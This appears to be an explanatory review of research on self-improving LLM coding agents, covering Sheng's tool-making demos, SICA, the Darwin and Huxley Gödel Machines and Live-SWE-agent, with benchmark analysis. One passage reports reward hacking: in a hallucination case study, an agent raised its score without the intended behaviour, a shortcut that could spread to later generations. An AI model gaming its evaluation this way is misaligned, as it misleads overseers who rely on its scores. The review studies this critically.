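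The agent wrote `editfile.py` and ran it once without arguments. It saw the instructions and said the tool was ready, although it hadn't yet edited anything. When the user asked for a full test, the agent copied the poem and ran all four functions on the copy, printing the file with `viewfile.py` after each one. Every result was correct. Replacing the first two lines with a single new one left five lines, the deletion removed the right line, and the final command left the file empty.

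The transcript is good evidence that both tools worked, because a reader can compare each printed result with the original six lines. The editor was probably the more useful tool, because the Windows command line already has a command, `type`, that prints a whole file, but no equally simple one for replacing lines 40 to 45 of a program.

### A text-search tool, saved with the editor

Sheng cleared the message history before the second demonstration, so the agent had no record of making its tools. The user told it that `viewfile.py` and `editfile.py` were available and suggested running them without arguments. The agent ran them, read the instructions they printed, and correctly described what each tool did.

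This is a small example of tools outlasting the conversation that produced them. The agent had no list of its tools, though, and relied on the user for the names of both files. Finding the right script would be harder in a folder of two hundred, which is why Voyager and FRIDAY had ways to search their stored tools.

The user next asked for a tool to find relevant passages in a text file using `rank-bm25`, an existing Python package. BM25 is a formula that ranks passages by how often they contain the words of a query, giving more weight to rare words and less to matches in long passages. The agent wrote a program that scores each line of a file this way. It then saved the program with a tool it had made earlier:

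`python editfile.py replace-all retrieval_tool.py`

The command doesn't specify where the new text comes from, so the editor read it from `python_1.txt`, where the control code had just put the program.

The user had the agent test the tool by searching for "Chosen One" in a file of fantasy lore. The tool returned three lines, with scores of 5.78, 3.76 and 3.73. The phrase appears once in each, and the lines are 32, 68 and 69 words long, respectively. BM25 should rank shorter lines higher when the matches differ only in length, as it did here. The agent then summarised the three lines accurately.

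One of the agent's own tools had helped it make another, as the third of the five tests requires. The test also requires considering what would have happened without the first tool. The agent could have typed `copy python_1.txt retrieval_tool.py`, as it did when it saved every other tool in the paper. The editor replaced one short command with another, so the agent would have lost nothing without it. An example of the agent using the editor to repair a few lines in the middle of a long program would have been far more persuasive.

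The search tool ranked its results, which no single Windows command does. The built-in `findstr` can print every line that contains "Chosen One", but not in order of relevance. Ranking matters when a query has several words and many lines contain some of them, but it mattered much less for one distinctive phrase.

Some steps also seem to be missing from the transcript. In its last message, the agent calls the search tool "updated" and says that it "now" seems to work, but the transcript shows no update. The editor's instructions are worded differently from those in the first demonstration, as if someone had changed the tool in between. Sheng says that he edited the transcripts for length and readability, so they may omit failed attempts.

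### Google search and the summary of an essay

The user began the third demonstration by asking for a tool that would search the internet through Google's search API and print the top results, five by default. They also supplied an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use an online service. The agent wrongly replied that it couldn't use the key in its environment and would only show what such a program might look like. It wrote the program anyway, along with a settings file that had a made-up placeholder instead of the search engine ID the service needed.

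When the control code ran the program, Google rejected the request. The agent identified the placeholder as a likely cause. At the time, anyone using the service first had to set up a custom search engine on Google's website, and a program couldn't do this. When the user asked whether the agent could create the search engine, it said it couldn't and gave seven steps for doing it by hand. The user followed them and pasted in its ID. The agent put this in the settings file, ran a trial search and got five results.

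The next request gave the agent much more freedom. The user asked it to look up the essays of Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, and summarise one it found interesting. The user said the agent might need more tools and should use its own judgement in making them. The agent planned to find the page listing the essays, collect the links, choose an essay, fetch its text and summarise it.

The agent's search tool found the right page at once. The agent then wrote `fetch_essays.py` to extract the links, but the script added each essay's filename to the end of the list page's address, producing malformed endings such as `articles.htmlwisdom.html`. The agent noticed the error and rewrote the script, and the second run produced 225 usable links. Its explanation of the fault was incomplete. It said that a slash was missing, but adding only a slash would have given `articles.html/wisdom.html`,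 which is still wrong. Sheng omits the agent's code throughout the paper, so readers can't see the actual correction. Still, this is the most convincing independent work in the three demonstrations, because the agent found and fixed an error in its own tool using only the tool's output.

The agent chose the essay "How to Think for Yourself", which it called recent although it dated from November 2020. To read it, the agent wrote `summarize_essay.py`. It introduced the program by explaining that proper summarising would require a language model such as BERT or GPT, so it could offer only a simplified version that printed the essay's first few lines. It seems to have overlooked that it was a GPT model and needed only the text to summarise the essay itself.

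The program printed only the essay's opening, which broke off in the middle of a sentence. The agent summarised Graham's remarks about scientists and investors in this excerpt, added that the rest of the essay "presumably" explored independent thinking, and recommended that the user read it on the website. The loop stopped because this reply contained no code, leaving the task unfinished.

Simply printing the whole essay would have fixed the failure. This version of GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens at once, many times the length of an ordinary essay. But the agent's own tool printed only the opening, and neither the agent nor anything else in the loop detected the fault. It was harder to see than the malformed links, because the opening of an essay looks like a reasonable result.

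The table shows where the idea for each tool came from.

| Tool | Purpose | Who decided on it | How the agent saved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `viewfile.py` | Show all or part of a file | User | `copy` |
| `editfile.py` | Replace or delete text | User, with a detailed specification | `copy` |
| `retrieval_tool.py` | Rank lines by relevance | User, who named the package | `editfile.py` |
| `search_google.py` | Search the internet | User, who named the service | `copy` |
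| `fetch_essays.py` | Extract links from a web page | Agent | `copy` |
| `summarize_essay.py` | Print the start of a web page | Agent | `copy` |

The agent chose only the last two tools, after the user suggested that more might be necessary. One needed a repair and the other was unsuited to its purpose. Two tools are too few to say much about GPT-4's judgement in choosing them, but the larger claim depends on that judgement. If a person has to notice that an agent lacks an editor and then specify one, the person is doing much of the improving.

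### How much the demonstrations establish

Sheng presents the demonstrations as tutorials. He says that he may have "cherry-picked" relatively error-free examples, that he put ease of understanding first, and that the work is less rigorous than research with a fuller experimental method. He reports no scores, and he doesn't say how often the agent would succeed if it repeated the same task, or how it would do with a plain terminal and no tools of its own.

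The transcripts show that, by April 2024, a commercially available model could write small working programs on request, save them and call them again. Most of the tools did what the user had asked, and readers can check several of them from the printed output.

The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that such agents can complete complex tasks they can't solve at first. None of the demonstrations tests this, because the agent never tries a task before it has the tool. In the first two, the user asks for a tool and then sets an exercise to test it.

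Internet search comes closest to a new ability, since a bare terminal has no search engine. But the agent lacked the key and the search engine's ID, which a person had to supply. With those, `curl`, a program for fetching web pages that comes with Windows 11, could have sent Google the same request in one line. `curl` could also have fetched the list of essays and the essay itself. The agent's tools returned tidier text, which probably made the work easier, but they didn't let the agent do anything new.

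The tasks also don't become steadily harder as the tools accumulate. The agent didn't use the viewer or the editor in the third demonstration, and it didn't use the text-search tool to find or read the essay, although that tool could have picked out relevant passages. For the essay task, it used the Google tool and two new programs. The transcripts mostly show separate tools for separate jobs, although Sheng describes a progression from basic file tools to more complex ones.

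No one can repeat the demonstrations exactly anymore. Sheng didn't include the agent's programs in the paper, and OpenAI shut off the model on March 26, 2026, according to a comment on *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Google no longer accepts new customers for the search service and will end it on January 1, 2027, according to the documentation for Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. The agent's search tool, if Sheng still has it, will then stop working. Self-made tools need maintenance when the services they depend on change, and Sheng's loop has no way of checking old tools.

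### A comparison using the same model

One month after Sheng's paper, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a viewer, an editor and search commands could help the same version of GPT-4. People designed these tools, so the study wasn't about self-improvement, but it supplies the baseline that Sheng's demonstrations lack. Its shell-only agent, adapted from InterCode, was close to Sheng's starting point. InterCode is an earlier framework for models that write code, run it and see the result, and Sheng names it as the foundation for his own environment.

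Each agent attempted SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks drawn from SWE-bench, with a limit of $4 per task. Some versions of the agent also received a worked example of such a task.

| Set-up | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Shell only, no demonstration | 7.3 |
| Shell only | 11.0 |
| Shell with viewer, editor and search, no demonstration | 16.3 |
| Shell with viewer, editor and search | 18.0 |
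| Same, without the editor | 10.3 |
| Same, without the search commands | 15.7 |
| Same, with search results shown one at a time | 12.0 |
| Same, with the viewer showing whole files | 12.7 |

With a demonstration, the tools raised the score by 7 percentage points, or 21 tasks out of 300. Without one, they raised it by 9. (Yang and colleagues also give a figure of 10.7 points, but that compares the full system with a demonstration to the shell without one.)

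The editor accounted for most of the difference. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the agent did about as well as the one with only a shell. Even with the editor, GPT-4 often made faulty edits. On the full SWE-bench, the editor rejected at least one edit in just over half of the runs. So when Sheng's user asked for an editor at the start, the request addressed a weakness of the model.

Small design details had large effects. SWE-agent's file viewer shows up to 100 lines at a time, and replacing it with one that shows the whole file lowered the score by 5.3 points. The editor rejects edits that introduce syntax errors and immediately displays the changed passage. Turning off the syntax check alone lowered the score by 3 points. When the search command presented its results one at a time, the agent tended to go through all of them, using up its budget, and it solved fewer tasks than it did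 with no special search command.

Sheng's agent made several of the choices that did badly in this comparison. Its viewer shows the whole file unless the agent asks for a range, and its editor prints nothing after a change. The user had asked for the viewer to work this way but hadn't mentioned what the editor should print. Sheng's agent stopped working on a tool once it ran correctly, whereas Yang and colleagues watched their agent struggle with sample tasks, changed the tools, and then tried different settings to see which scored best.

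The results make his idea more plausible, because they show that the right tools could make GPT-4 considerably better at real programming work without changing its weights. They also suggest that writing a working tool is easier than finding out which version of it helps most. To improve itself this way, an agent would need repeated trials and some measure of success, and Sheng's loop has neither.

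### The limits Sheng acknowledges

Sheng expects his method to work less well with a weaker model, because it depends on the model's ability to reason and write code. Zelikman and colleagues had seen something similar with STOP. Sheng adds that other models may need different prompts.

He also accepts that such an agent will be unable to do many difficult tasks without human help, and gives the search engine as an example. He still calls the agent's ability to collaborate with the user impressive. That seems fair, since the agent recognised a step it couldn't take and gave instructions good enough for the user to complete it. But an agent that must ask a person for every account, key and permission will improve only as fast as someone answers.

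Sheng warns that letting a model run whatever code it writes exposes the computer to serious security risks, which he did not study. He suggests restricting what the agent can reach and change. In his own transcripts, the user pasted a private key into the conversation, the agent wrote it to an unprotected text file, and the agent's search program later printed it in an error message. The control code also ran commands that the agent had apparently meant only as examples. These commands were harmless, but if the agent had been explaining how to delete a folder, the code could have deleted it. Sheng also recommends human supervision, because such agents can make damaging errors and their long-term risks are hard to predict.

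He predicts that the method will become more effective as models improve. Newer models write better tools, but they also do more with a plain shell, so a rising success rate alone would not confirm his prediction. The gap between the agent with its tools and the same model without them would have to persist or grow. Researchers did not publish measurements of a closely related idea until late 2025.

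## 2025: agents that rewrite their own code over many generations

In 2025 researchers built agents with the repeated trials and measure of success that Sheng's loop lacked. Each agent was a folder of Python code that called a fixed language model, and one of its jobs was to edit that code. Control code ran the edited version on benchmark tasks, recorded its score, and used the scores of all versions so far to choose which one to develop next. Each round is called a generation, and the stored versions are called the archive.

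The theoretical model for such agents is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current goals. In practice, no one can supply such proofs for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one set-up but confuses the agent in another. The systems of 2025 therefore made each change first and measured its effect afterwards. Measurements are much easier to get than proofs, but a good result can be due to chance, and the test can measure the wrong thing.

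### Building on the best version so far

SICA, the agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), started with much more than a terminal. It could run shell commands, open and overwrite files, and use a calculator. It could also pass work to three sub-agents, each with its own instructions, for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. Every 30 seconds, an "overseer" (a separate call to a model) checked whether the agent was stuck or had strayed from its task, and could cancel the work. Most of the system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for the reasoning sub-agent.

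In each round, the control code ran the newest version on a set of benchmarks. The best version so far then looked through the archive, chose an improvement and wrote it into the code, producing the next version. "Best" meant the highest utility, which Robeyns and colleagues define as:

U = 0.5p + 0.25(1 − cost / $10) + 0.25(1 − time / 300 s)

Here p is the benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and the cost and time are those of a single problem. If the agent runs for 300 seconds, the control code stops it and halves the utility. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. One that solves it in 290 seconds for $9 gets about 0.53. One that gives up after 30 seconds and spends $0.50 gets about 0.46. Half of the utility depends on cost and time, so the search could raise the utility without the agent solving more problems.

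Over 15 rounds, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly from 17% to a peak of 53%, at an API cost of about $7,000. The score reached 38% in round 4, fell to 27% in round 8, jumped to 47% in round 9, dropped back to 27% in round 13 and peaked in round 14. The last version scored 51%.

The agent's most useful tools were for finding and changing code. At first it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon wrote tools that changed a range of lines or applied a diff (a list of lines to remove and add). In round 9 it wrote a tool that parses Python code to find where the program defines a given name. Robeyns and colleagues credit this tool with improvements on several benchmarks, though they note that it may have taken advantage of their tasks being mostly in Python.

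Part of the rise from 17% to 53% reflects the five-minute limit. Robeyns and colleagues say that the limit probably made the first score understate the model's ability, and that much of the early improvement came from editing files faster. The faster agent is more useful, but it may not be able to fix any bugs that the original couldn't have fixed in ten minutes. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

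SICA gained little in a second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The starting agent averaged 76% across the two sets, although o3-mini on its own, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 87% and 79%. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning steps SICA added in later rounds interrupted a model that already reasoned well. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on agents that evolve their own scaffolds, lists this as a critical negative result.

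The experiment also had no control in which an unchanging agent made the edits, so it can't show whether SICA became better at improving itself or just accumulated changes that the first version could have made. Early ideas strongly influenced later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, its later suggestions were often variations on it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: keeping every working version

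Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid getting stuck this way by keeping weaker agents instead of discarding them. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), starts with one agent that has two tools, one for running bash commands and an editor that can display or replace only whole files. The agent has no internet access, but it can install common Linux and Python packages from a local copy. In the SWE-bench experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

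Each round has four steps:

1. The control code picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.

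The agent can't change how the control code picks parents or how o1 writes its proposals. *Hyperagents* (2026) later relaxed this restriction. An 80-round run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Agents that build their tools during a task, such as Live-SWE-agent, avoid the time and expense of this search.

The rule for picking parents balances an agent's score against how often the search has already used it. If α is an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight is

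w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. An agent that scores 50% and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the control code is slightly more likely to pick the weaker one. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it solves every task.

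Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always continued from the top scorer would not have built on either.

The best agent solved 50.0% of its 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. In a separate run on Polyglot, with o3-mini attempting the tasks, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, well above the score of Aider, which people had developed against this benchmark for over a year.

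### What the agents changed

Zhang and colleagues list the edits that led to their best SWE-bench agent. The first makes the agent check its own patch. If the patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again with a note explaining what went wrong, for up to three attempts in total. The next lets the editor show a range of lines instead of the whole file. A later edit lets the editor replace specific text. Another makes the agent produce several solutions and use a model to pick the best.

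The agent could already view a range of lines without the line-range viewer, and the description of its original bash tool even suggested `sed -n 10,25p` for viewing lines 10 to 25. The viewer may well have helped anyway, as a similar one had in SWE-agent. The DGM arrived at several features that SWE-agent's human designers had already chosen. It either found them by trial or used what its models had learned about them in training.

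Making several attempts at a task is a different kind of improvement, because it raises the success rate by using more computation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run. The second of the five tests requires a gain at a fixed budget, and the rise from 20.0% to 50.0% doesn't meet that requirement because the starting agent had only one attempt at each task.

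### Removing self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. In one, the starting agent made every edit, so the agents under development improved but the editor didn't. Another had no archive and always continued from the latest version that could still edit code. The third, called "greedy," kept the archive but always picked the top scorer as the parent, as SICA does.

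| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

The first comparison is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. With an editor that never improved, the search still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. So a fixed agent, a way to score its edits and many attempts were enough to produce more than half of the improvement. The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot may have come from agents getting better at editing agents.

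Some evidence supports that reading. Over 80 rounds, the full system produced 41 child agents that could still edit code (about 51%), compared with 26 (32.5%) when the starting agent made every edit. But the comparison doesn't meet the fifth test, because the improved editors worked on different agents from those the starting agent worked on, and the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice the roughly $10,000 spent on the run with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats for the reduced versions.

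The version without an archive gained almost nothing, which mainly shows that a search needs a way to recover from a bad edit. The greedy version had one, and it closed most of the gap to the full system. The remaining gap, 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, better measures what the search gained by also developing weaker agents.

### A higher score without the intended behaviour

In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for ways to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up. One agent raised its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In an evolutionary search, a high score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, so its shortcut can spread to later generations. STOP's faulty scoring function had caused the same problem in 2023.

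In the coding experiments, the o1 model saw each failed task's hidden tests when it proposed an improvement, so it could have suggested code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues told it to avoid changes that would help with only one project or issue, and they found no such cheating when they read through the logs and edits. This kind of inspection can catch a hard-coded answer but is less likely to catch a general-looking change that happens to suit the benchmark. The DGM also used the same tasks to suggest changes, choose parents and report the main scores, three uses that Zhou and colleagues want kept separate.

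### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

SICA and the DGM both favour parents with high benchmark scores, on the assumption that an agent that is good at fixing software will also be good at improving agents. By autumn 2025 a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia had built a system on the DGM's published code that drops this assumption. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a high-scoring agent can have disappointing descendants while a weaker one founds a line that keeps improving. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built Voyager.)

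Their remedy borrows a term from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. The clade metaproductivity of an agent a, or CMP, is the score one can expect from the best agent in its clade once the search is over:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over every a′ in the clade of a

U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E averages over the ways in which the rest of the search might go. No one can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

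estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in the clade / tasks attempted in the clade

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children pass 20, 22 and 18. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 30, 33 and 33. A's own score is 50% and B's is 40%, and the DGM's rule would pick A nearly twice as often as B. Pooling each agent's results with its children's gives 90 out of 240 (37.5%) for A's clade and 120 out of 240 (50%) for B's, so the HGM would favor B.

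The estimate is an average, whereas the definition uses the best result. Wang and colleagues narrow this gap by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the pool. They choose both the parent and the agent to test by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing known successes against untried options. For each agent, the control code draws a random success rate from the range that the agent's results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As the budget runs out, the ranges shrink and the code settles on the agents with the highest success rates.

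The HGM also tests agents one task at a time. The DGM runs a new child through the whole first stage of testing even if it fails nine tasks in a row, whereas the HGM can switch to an older agent that looks better. The HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

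To check for the mismatch, Wang and colleagues used finished searches to compare what each system had predicted for an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match, and 0 would mean no linear relation. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the agent's own score had a correlation of 0.44 in SICA's search and 0.29 in the DGM's. The HGM's estimate had a correlation of 0.78, even with the branch containing the best descendant left out. These figures give more weight to agents that were tested more. Without that weighting, the HGM's lead is much smaller on SWE-bench, at 0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM, but larger on Polyglot.

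The evidence for a mismatch is therefore fairly good, since an agent's own score was a weak guide in every case. The evidence that the HGM fixes it is weaker, because its estimate can draw on results from other descendants, which a new agent doesn't have. Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine, provided that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and searching for proofs uses no resources. The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of CMP, so it guarantees nothing about an estimate from a few hundred tests.

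In a direct comparison, all three systems started from nearly the same agent as the DGM's original starting agent, but used newer models and had a limit of 800 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (%) | CPU-hours | Polyglot (%) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

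On SWE-bench, the HGM beat the DGM by 34 tasks to 32, too small a difference to show that it finds better agents. The time it saved is much clearer, although some of the saving comes from running many edits and tests in parallel rather than from the new way of judging agents. SICA failed after 360 attempts because its prompts had grown longer than the model allowed. The experiments for all three systems cost about $5,000 in total, much less than one run of the original DGM.

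Wang and colleagues came closest to starting from a terminal in a larger run, where they removed the file editor and left bash as the agent's only tool. They used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 8,000 attempts and a time limit of five hours. With GPT-5 mini, the starting agent solved 53.2% of the tasks and the final one solved 61.4%, or 41 more tasks. This was the highest score on the public leaderboard for an agent using that model. The gain was much smaller than the DGM's 30 points, but it came from a much higher start. The starting agent, a stronger model with just a shell, already scored higher than the agent the DGM produced after 80 rounds, though on a larger set of tasks.

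Some edits changed the improvement process itself. One agent changed its code to make several modifications in a row when the control code asked for one. Wang and colleagues find this interesting because no person had told it to, but they don't measure whether the change led to better descendants. Other agents saved records of their edits in files that later agents edited. Wang and colleagues found the resulting records of changes to records of changes "mind-bending" to read.

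### How much of a gain could be luck?

All three systems test many agents and report one of the best, and the best score in a large group is usually a lucky one. Suppose that 80 agents are equally good, that each has a true success rate of 50%, and that each attempts 60 independent tasks. The standard error of one agent's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.4 standard errors above the mean. So one should expect the best of these agents to score about 66%, which is 16 points too high, even though it is no better than the others.

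For a search like the DGM's, 16 points is an upper bound on the average effect of luck. Real agents differ in ability, so a lucky but poor agent can still lose to a good one with ordinary luck. About half of the DGM's children also dropped out before the 60-task stage. In addition, agents rarely have an even chance of solving every task. If an agent always solves 20 of the 60, never solves another 20 and has an even chance on each of the rest, its average is still 50%, but the standard error falls to 3.7 points and the bound to about 9. The bound covers only chance, so an agent that has adapted to those particular tasks could be overrated by more.

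The same calculation for SICA, with 16 versions and 50 tasks, gives a bound of about 12 points. Luck can't explain most of its 36-point rise, but it could explain many of the differences between neighbouring versions.

Larger tests are the simplest protection against lucky scores. When the DGM gives a promising agent 140 more tasks, a lucky excess of 16 points on the first 60 shrinks to about 5 over all 200. In the Polyglot run, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. The apparent gain fell from 24 points to 16.5 because of luck, adaptation to the 50 tasks, or both.

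As a further safeguard, the HGM picks its final agent using a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, apparently the rate that the agent has a 99% chance of exceeding given its results. An agent that has passed 9 of 10 tasks gets about 53%, and one that has passed 45 of 60 gets about 60%, so the second ranks higher despite its lower average. Wang and colleagues were cautious because many of their agents passed nearly everything at first and then did worse. Easy tasks finish sooner, so their results arrive first.

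Zhang and colleagues tried changing the model and also changing the benchmark. Either change is a stronger check, because an agent that did well in the search only by luck can't be expected to be lucky again.

| Where the DGM developed the agent | New test | Starting agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
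| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The first three rows make luck a very unlikely explanation for the SWE-bench result. The agent kept its advantage with two new models, and on Polyglot it nearly matched the agent that the DGM had developed on that benchmark. The last two rows are much weaker evidence that the improvements generalise, although Zhang and colleagues count them as such. Gains of about 1 point suggest that the Polyglot agent's changes mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

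The starting score in the first row is also odd, because the starting agent solved no more tasks with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.0%) than with the older model. The agent's design probably limited the newer model, perhaps because its editor could only replace whole files. If so, some of the 40-point gain came from removing a limitation that people had built in.

Wang and colleagues tested their final bash-only agent on 207 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, leaving out those that also appear in Verified. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for SWE-agent. It solved 11 more tasks than its starting version and one more than SWE-agent, which supports their description of the result as human-level but not a claim to have beaten the human designers. The tasks were new to the search, but Lite and Verified draw on the same Python projects,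 so the agent may have benefited from familiarity with them. It also scored 27.0% on a set of more recent tasks from SWE-bench-Live, 2.3 points above the previous leader. Wang and colleagues report no score for the starting agent on that set, so it is unclear how much the rewriting contributed.

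## Late 2025: building tools in the middle of a task

The self-rewriting agents needed hundreds or thousands of task attempts to improve, and each search produced one fixed program for every task. In November, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced an approach that needed much less computation. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, they gave an agent only bash and prompted it to write its own tools while it worked on a bug. They don't cite Sheng, but their agent's starting point is nearly the same as his. Unlike him, they tested their agent on hundreds of tasks and compared it with one that used the same model and only bash, as test 2 requires.

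### The agent underneath

Live-SWE-agent is a modified version of mini-SWE-agent, which comes from the developers of SWE-bench and SWE-agent. In 2024, they found that a purpose-built viewer, editor and search commands helped GPT-4 considerably. They later asked on the mini-swe-agent project page whether an agent could be 100 times simpler and still work nearly as well. They wrote an agent class of about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer.

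The only tool mini-swe-agent has is bash. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, points out that it doesn't need function calling, a feature that lets a model request a tool in a fixed format. Instead, the control code looks for a command in the text of the model's reply.

In the version that Xia and colleagues built on, each reply from the model contains a short explanation and one block of bash. Every command runs in a new shell, so a change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command. Files do carry over, so a saved script can serve as a tool. If a command prints 10,000 characters or more, the model sees only the first and last 5,000. The agent stops when the model submits its patch, or after 250 steps or $3 of spending.

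The prompt also recommends that the agent read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, run the script again, and then try some unusual cases. The bash-only agent therefore writes small programs too, but it has no instructions to build tools for itself.

SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent for its Bash Only leaderboard, so that differences in score reflect the models and not the code around them. By 2026 this leaderboard had become SWE-bench's default view of results on Verified. Researchers also build on mini-SWE-agent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a later system that rewrites its own code, starts its coding searches from it.

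### Two additions to the prompt

Xia and colleagues kept mini-SWE-agent's loop and changed only the text given to the model. They first added instructions to the opening prompt for saving a Python script and running it from the command line. Under these instructions, tools should have informative output and error messages, but they don't have to be general if they help with the current task. The model must also create at least a simple editing tool and use it instead of bash commands.

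The second addition is a prompt that the control code adds after each command's output. It tells the model to reflect on its work so far and decide whether any new tool would help, even if it can already use basic bash commands. When the output is too long to show in full, the model gets a warning instead, with several suggestions, including writing a tool to view fewer lines.

These prompts encourage the model quite strongly to make tools. Sheng's user asked for an editor once, in conversation, but Xia and colleagues ask for one in every task. The model still has to decide how the editor works, what other tools to write and when.

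Xia and colleagues have the agent write tools during a task instead of writing them all at the start. They argue that the need for a tool often becomes clear only partway through, and that a large ready-made set can distract the model. That is plausible, but they didn't compare their agent with one that had to make its tools first.

### An editor, a search tool and a reader of library records

The editing tool that Xia and colleagues print can replace, insert or delete text. Its main advantage over `sed`, the usual shell command for such edits, is what happens when an edit fails. Suppose a file contains `timeout = 30` and the agent runs this command:

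`sed -i 's/timeout=30/timeout=60/' client.py`

The spaces around the equals sign prevent a match, so `sed` changes nothing, prints nothing and returns a success code. The agent may then run the tests, see the same failure and conclude that its idea was wrong, even though the file never changed. The self-made editor prints a warning that it couldn't find the old text. An agent could get the same information by running `git diff` after each edit, but it would have to remember to run the extra command.

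Another script, `search_code.py`, searches for a piece of text and prints the lines around each match. It skips folders that rarely matter and stops after 20 matches, so the results don't take up too much of the model's input. One long `grep` command can do roughly the same, but Xia and colleagues found that agents without such a tool often took several steps to do a simple search.

Some tools were specific to one project. Open Library, a catalogue of books, uses MARC files, a format for library records that is partly binary and so unreadable when printed directly. While working on a bug in how the project handled these files, the agent wrote `marc_analyzer.py`, which opens a record and prints the relevant fields, such as a book's languages. This let the agent see what the test files contained. The script was probably quick to write because it imports Open Library's own code for reading MARC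 and only has to display the results.

To fix a bug in Navidrome, a Go project, the agent wrote a script that finds where a file defines its functions and data structures and where the file uses a given name. Xia and colleagues say this tool let the agent solve a problem that the best earlier agent had failed to solve. One success is weak evidence for that, since a second attempt without the tool might also have succeeded.

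Simple bash commands like `cat` and `grep` can't easily do what the MARC tool does, as the paper says, but the bash-only agent can also write and run Python, and its prompt already tells it to write a script to reproduce the bug. Both agents could have written `marc_analyzer.py`. The experiment therefore tests whether encouraging a model to make tools helps, not whether the tools let it do things it otherwise couldn't.

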